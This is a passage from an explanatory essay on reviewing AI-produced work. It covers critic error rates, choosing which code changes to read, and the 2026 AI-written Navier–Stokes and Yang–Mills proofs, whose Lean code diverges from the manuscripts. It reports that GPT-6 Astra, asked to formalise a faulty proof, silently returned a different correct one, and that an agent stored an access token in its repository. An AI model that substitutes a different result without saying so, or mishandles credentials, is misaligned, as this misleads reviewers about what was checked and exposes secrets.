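Suppose a critic checks each of the 1,000 steps in the running example, with the same error rates as the customer-service judge. The critic finds the one false step about 60 per cent of the time and also raises about 18 false objections. A second model then throws out nine in ten of the false objections and one in ten of the true ones. That leaves about two false objections, few enough for a person to read, but the chance that the false step is among the objections falls to 54 per cent, because the second model sometimes discards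 a true objection and can't recover a flaw that the critic missed.

### Choosing what to read

He and his colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. Companies should first consider the harm a fault could do. Suppose a reviewer can catch any fault in a change by reading it for an hour. A change to payment software has a 1 per cent chance of a fault that would take 600 hours to fix, so reading it saves six hours on average. A change to the layout of a settings page has a 20 per cent chance of a fault that would take two hours to fix, so reading it saves only 24 minutes on average. The reviewer should read the payment change first, although it is much less likely to have a fault.

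A good record can justify reading less, but the more harm a fault could do, the longer the record needs to be. *Counting the Bandages* recommends about 3/q audits without a fault before skipping review, where q is the highest acceptable error rate for that kind of task. In its example, skipping review of changes to the settings page makes sense if fewer than half of them have faults, which takes about six clean audits to support. For payment changes, the limit is one in 600, which takes about 1,800. Few teams will collect that many, so most should keep reading payment changes.

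Novelty is a reasonable second guide, because old tests and experience are little help in judging a new kind of change. But code that looks familiar can behave in unfamiliar ways. Most of the faults in the Bun port came from lines that looked the same in Zig and Rust but behaved differently. A reviewer who skipped everything familiar would have missed them. Listing the known differences between the languages and searching for each could have caught many of these faults.

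Reviewers can also put off checking a change that is easy to undo. A team can release new code to a few volunteers and go back to the old version if something breaks, although this catches only faults that somebody notices. Reviewers need to read changes that are hard to undo beforehand, however small they look. During the research experiments, one of the agents saved an access token, which works like a password, in its code repository. Deleting it later wouldn't help if somebody had already copied it.

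## Two AI-written proofs of 2026: Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills

In autumn 2026 OpenAI announced AI-written proofs about two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Each proof came as a manuscript for people and a formal version in Lean. Lean accepted both formal versions, so the disputes since then have been about what that acceptance shows.

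### A smooth force and an infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. If u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an external force such as gravity, then

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu = f.

The prize question is whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed somewhere within a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. It is easy to write down a flow that blows up, substitute it into the left-hand side and calculate the force it would need. But that force normally becomes infinite too, so the flow doesn't settle the question. The hard part is finding a flow whose terms on the left grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the force f stays smooth.

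OpenAI's announcement of 8 September 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, describes such a flow, a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches, speeding up as it shrinks while its energy stays finite. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had the idea of building a suitable force. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they had stacked infinitely many layers of flow, each with a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth enough for the prize.

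OpenAI began work on 1 September with an unreleased model, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. The group of agents that found the proof had about 10,000 working at once. They sent 2.7 million messages, wrote about 130 billion tokens, and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. A second model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates the computing cost at $6 million to $10 million.

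Reporters heard about the result on a press call before outsiders could see the proof (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*). OpenAI then released the Lean code and a 166-page manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. Length was not the main obstacle, since a specialist reading a page an hour could finish in about a month. Gómez-Serrano and other mathematicians believed the result mainly because the Lean code compiled, and said they had learned very little from the paper so far.

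Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge had been working on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's products. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI knew more about their approach than it has admitted. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before it was public, but can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. A proof assistant can't settle this dispute, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the idea.

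### The official problem and the one people cared about

Charles Fefferman's description of the Navier–Stokes problem for the Clay Institute lists four statements, and proving any one counts as a solution. Statements A and B are that a flow with no external force always stays smooth, A in infinite space and B in a space that repeats. Statements C and D are that some flow with a smooth external force breaks down, C in infinite space and D in a space that repeats. OpenAI proved C and D. A and C can both be true, so the proof leaves open whether a flow can break down without an external force.

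Most experts had wanted to know about the case without a force. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett (2026) quotes Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago as saying that the Clay problem is settled but the main problem is not. On 17 September three mathematicians posted a proof that the method can't be extended to the force-free case, because removing the specially designed force also removes the blow-up. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was nevertheless "thrilled".

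The Lean check has no bearing on this disagreement. People chose the official statement 26 years earlier, and it turned out to allow an answer that many of them find unsatisfying. Anyone who relies on a long proof therefore also has to check whether it proves the statement they need.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* of 11 September 2026 calls the problem "apparently" settled and the institute's process "deliberately unhurried". TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* explains that the institute's rules require a solution to appear first in an approved academic outlet. The solution must then stand for at least two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians, so the institute can't award the prize before late 2028. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

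### Four derivatives in the paper, five in the code

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that the manuscript and the code contain different arguments, so Lean's check of the code does not verify the manuscript.

The team begins with a small example, the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A faulty proof relies on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and the claim that both factors are never negative. The factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 the formula equals 1 and this product equals −1. The team asked GPT-6 Astra to write the faulty argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It instead returned a correct proof based on the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, which could mislead a reader into thinking the original argument was correct.

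Something similar can happen in a 166-page paper, where one lemma solves an equation by splitting a function F into waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂). Apart from a constant, the solution divides each wave by (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂, which can be close to zero. For k = (12, −5) it is about −0.029, so dividing by it makes the wave 34 times larger. In general, the division can magnify a wave by up to a constant times 1 + |k|, where |k| is the length of k.

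The lemma bounds the solution and its first m derivatives. Its proof must show that the sum over all waves is finite, and each available derivative of F makes the terms smaller by one power of |k|. The number of waves with |k| near r grows in proportion to r, so if the terms shrink like 1/r³, their total at each length shrinks like 1/r², which is fast enough for the sum to be finite. The Lean code uses another result that makes the terms shrink like 1/r⁴.

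| What uses up derivatives of F | In the paper | In the Lean code |
|---|---|---|
| Taking m derivatives of the solution | m | m |
| Dividing by small numbers | 1 | 1 |
| Making the sum finite | 3 | 4 |
| Total | m + 4 | m + 5 |

By this count four extra derivatives are enough, so the paper's lemma may well be right. Lean also accepted the final theorem using the weaker version. But Lean never checked the lemma as printed, so a mathematician who quotes it in another proof can't rely on the code.

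The team's second example comes from a proof that two solutions must be the same. Let w be the difference between them, B the size of w within a distance of about R, and A a measure of how sharply w varies there. The paper limits a term involving the pressure to a constant times

(B + 1)√B / R + B^(3/4) / R^(7/4),

while the Lean code limits it to a constant times

(√B + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + B^(3/4) / R^(7/4).

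The last terms agree, but the paper's bound does not follow from the code's, because A can be large when B is small. The arguments also differ, since the paper cites a known theorem for one step and the code proves that step without it, using a derivative of w, which introduces A.

GPT-6 Astra reported each of these mismatches in a little over three minutes, and the team took far longer to confirm them by comparing the texts by hand. This is a promising use of an AI critic, since a person can check each objection. But in its questions to the model, the team named the lemma or bound and said it suspected a mistranslation. The two examples don't show how many mismatches the model would find without a hint, or how many false ones it would report.

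Bastounis and colleagues argue that OpenAI's manuscript needs the same peer review as any other, but they make no claim about whether its written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. That is quite possible, but in saying so OpenAI concedes the main point, because checking one proof does not verify the other.

### How hard is a faithful translation?

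The mismatches arise because an AI system that translates a proof typically revises its Lean code until the code compiles. Nothing in this process rewards the system for keeping the original argument, and if that argument is wrong, the system can get the code to compile only by changing the argument.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no translator can be perfect. Suppose a textbook defines N as the smallest n for which p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has no solution in whole numbers from 0 upwards, where p is a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the statement makes sense only if N exists. For a simpler polynomial, x₁ + x₂ − n, there is no N, because x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 is a solution for every n.

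Lean can accept a translation anyway. Its standard command for the smallest member of a set returns 0 if the set is empty, so the code sets N = 0 and r = 1 without warning and then proves the algebra. To avoid this, a translator has to know whether N exists. By the theorem, no algorithm can decide this for every such polynomial, even with an imaginary device that solves the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will ever stop. The device could determine whether p = 0 has a solution for any particular n, but the translator would have to search through infinitely many values of n. Adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition produces even harder problems, with no upper limit on their difficulty.

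The theorem rules out a general-purpose program that certifies translations the way a kernel certifies proofs. It concerns a translator that must give the right answer for every possible text, so it doesn't show that translating a particular paper faithfully is hard. A person who follows a fixed method faces the same limit. A translator could also write "if N exists" into the formal statement and leave the reader to decide whether N exists.

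A failed project gives a better idea of what happens in practice. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. The project relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Meta's paper reported that 56 per cent of the target statements in one book had been translated. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, looked for a translated statement in that book without a fatal error and found none. His finding covers only one book, but it suggests that the AI translators and reviewers were prone to the same mistakes.

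| Claim about Navier–Stokes | Checker | Method | What remained unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formal theorem is proved | Lean's kernel | Checked every step of the code | Whether the formal statement means what people intend |
| The theorem answers the official problem | Mathematicians, informally | Compared the result with statements C and D | The Clay Institute's own evaluation |
| The code follows the manuscript | Bastounis and colleagues | Compared selected passages, with an AI model and then by hand | Most of the manuscript. The passages they report did not match |
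| The manuscript's argument is right | Mathematicians who are still working through it | Ordinary reading | Much of the detail, since belief in the result rests mainly on the code |

### Five physicists and 1,147 pages

Yang–Mills theory underlies physicists' descriptions of three of the four fundamental forces. The prize problem is to construct the theory rigorously in four-dimensional space-time and prove that it has a *mass gap*, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

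Physicists can define Yang–Mills theory on a grid of points inside a box. To construct it rigorously, mathematicians have to shrink the grid spacing to zero, let the box grow infinitely large, and show that a sensible theory remains. Tadeusz Bałaban made much of the progress on this in the 1980s, and OpenAI's proof builds on his methods. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description of the problem, told Mint that with ten Bałabans the work would have been finished by the 1990s. He thinks the mass gap is still far off.

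OpenAI's model produced a written proof for Yang–Mills on 9 September, the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement. The Lean version took more than five weeks, until 16 October, whereas the Navier–Stokes one had taken 17 hours. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October without publishing either version of the proof. It had asked David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics, to form a committee to examine the work first. Troicki variant's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) lists the other members as Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov.

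On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied and published the Lean code, about a million lines, with an assessment. According to Mint, its members checked that the formal statement corresponded to the problem, and said they did not claim to fully understand the written proof. They did not check the proof line by line. The assessment came 15 days after the announcement. If the five members had split the 1,147 pages and read a page an hour, each would have needed almost six weeks of full-time work.

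This was a sensible division of labour, because these five were much better qualified to judge whether the theorem is about Yang–Mills theory than to find an error on page 800. Their approval therefore adds little to Lean's check of the proof. It is valuable as a judgement of the theorem's statement, and critics dispute that judgement.

### Does a limit count as a theory?

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects that OpenAI proved a weak form of existence that the prize description explicitly rules out. Jaffe, one of the five committee members, wrote that description with Witten.

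A *compactness* argument shows that at least one limit exists, but not that there is only one or what it is like. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … never settles down, but because all its terms lie between 0 and 1, some infinite selection of them must. The odd-numbered terms settle at 0 and the even-numbered terms at 1. If the approximate theories on larger and larger boxes behave like this sequence, there could be more than one limiting theory. The limit might even be a theory whose particles don't interact.

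The prize description excludes proofs of existence by compactness alone, "unless one also uses other techniques to establish properties of the limit". Its examples of such properties are the mass gap and the axioms that a quantum field theory should satisfy. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that the paper accompanying the code acknowledges that it proves neither the mass gap nor the uniqueness of the infinite-volume limit. Both sides therefore seem to agree that these results are missing, but they disagree about whether the properties the proof does establish are enough for the first half of the prize problem.

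According to Mint, the committee judged that they are. Woit's reading of the description seems more natural if the proof shows little about the limit, but the exception leaves some room for the committee's view. Specialists can settle much of this by comparing the properties in the formal statement with the description, which is far less work than reading the proof. They may still disagree about which properties a theory must have to count as Yang–Mills theory.

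Other experts quoted by Head Topics disagreed about how much the result matters. George Ellis, a South African cosmologist, doubted the claim. Vishnu Jejjala of the University of the Witwatersrand thought the result showed that AI systems can carry out long technical arguments when someone has set the goal and a computer can check each line. He added that the proof gave certainty without clarity, and that for physicists the reasoning is the real result. Witten called it a "very important milestone" but doubted it would change how physicists work.

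Besides pure Yang–Mills theory, OpenAI claimed to have constructed quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, and a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the theory of all known particles. Woit calls the second description deeply misleading because the theory has no Higgs field, which gives particles their mass in the Standard Model. A press release, which is all most people read, can misdescribe the theorem even if every line of Lean is correct.

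### A month without the manuscript

The committee at first kept the written proof to itself because, according to Hindustan Times, its members wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. They later explained that they had neither expected nor asked for the claim, and felt responsible for checking it carefully first.

That would have been a good reason for delay if OpenAI hadn't already announced the result. For two weeks after the announcement, outsiders had nothing to check, and they waited even longer for a written argument. Woit thinks the delay let misleading descriptions spread unchallenged. A group of mathematicians OpenAI had appointed to advise it on releasing results called for the details to come out immediately. Five readers who don't fully understand a proof are also unlikely to find its faults faster than the whole field would.

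Secrecy made even less sense once the Lean code was public. Within hours, people outside the committee were using AI agents to write accounts of the proof from the code and publishing them. These accounts need checking too, because translating an argument from Lean into prose can change its meaning, just as translating it from prose into Lean can. But they start from an argument that Lean has checked, which is a big advantage for a reader who wants to learn how the proof works.

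About a month after the announcement, the committee gave way to the criticism and released all the material it held, 1,147 pages covering all three theories. It also published assessments of the parts on quantum chromodynamics and the supposed completion of the Standard Model, which Woit considers very incomplete.

| Claim about Yang–Mills | Checker | Method | What remained unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
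| The formal theorem is proved | Lean's kernel | Checked about a million lines | Whether the formal statement means what people intend |
| The formal statement matches the problem | The five physicists | Compared it with the accepted formulation | Agreement from critics, who consider this form of existence too weak |
| The written proof is right | The committee at first, and anyone since its release | Reading | Most of it, since the committee does not claim to understand it fully |
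| The result completes the Standard Model | The committee, in part | A partial assessment | Most of the claim, which Woit rejects outright |
| The theory has a mass gap | Nobody | None | All of it, because OpenAI did not claim a proof |

### More results than readers

Both proofs addressed famous problems, so experts dropped other work to look at them. Few results get that much attention. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by the model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Even at one week each, a single specialist would need almost 14 years to read them all.

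Mathematicians had objected to this pace before the 722 appeared. On 11 September, 25 Fields Medal winners published a statement that solving problems is only a means to understanding. Bastounis and colleagues quote its warning that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". They also cite the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which warned that formal proofs can mislead when the translation between code and human concepts is wrong. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone but raised questions about credit and access to such tools.

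At a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, mathematicians complained that AI companies were publishing almost impenetrable papers while keeping the details of other results secret. Kevin Buzzard said the companies were doing only one part of the job, Hindustan Times reports. OpenAI has been inconsistent about secrecy. When it announced the Yang–Mills result, it immediately released the model's work on two other problems, the Kakeya conjecture and the exponential time hypothesis, so that experts could start on them.

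OpenAI set up its mathematics advisory group on 21 September, partly in response to the Fields medallists' statement. Martin Hairer, who signed the statement, is a member. The group advises on reviewing and releasing results, but OpenAI said in its announcement that the group would not advise on the pace of its internal mathematics work, NPR reports. The group can therefore ask for clearer papers and earlier release, but it can't limit the number of papers to what mathematicians have time to read.
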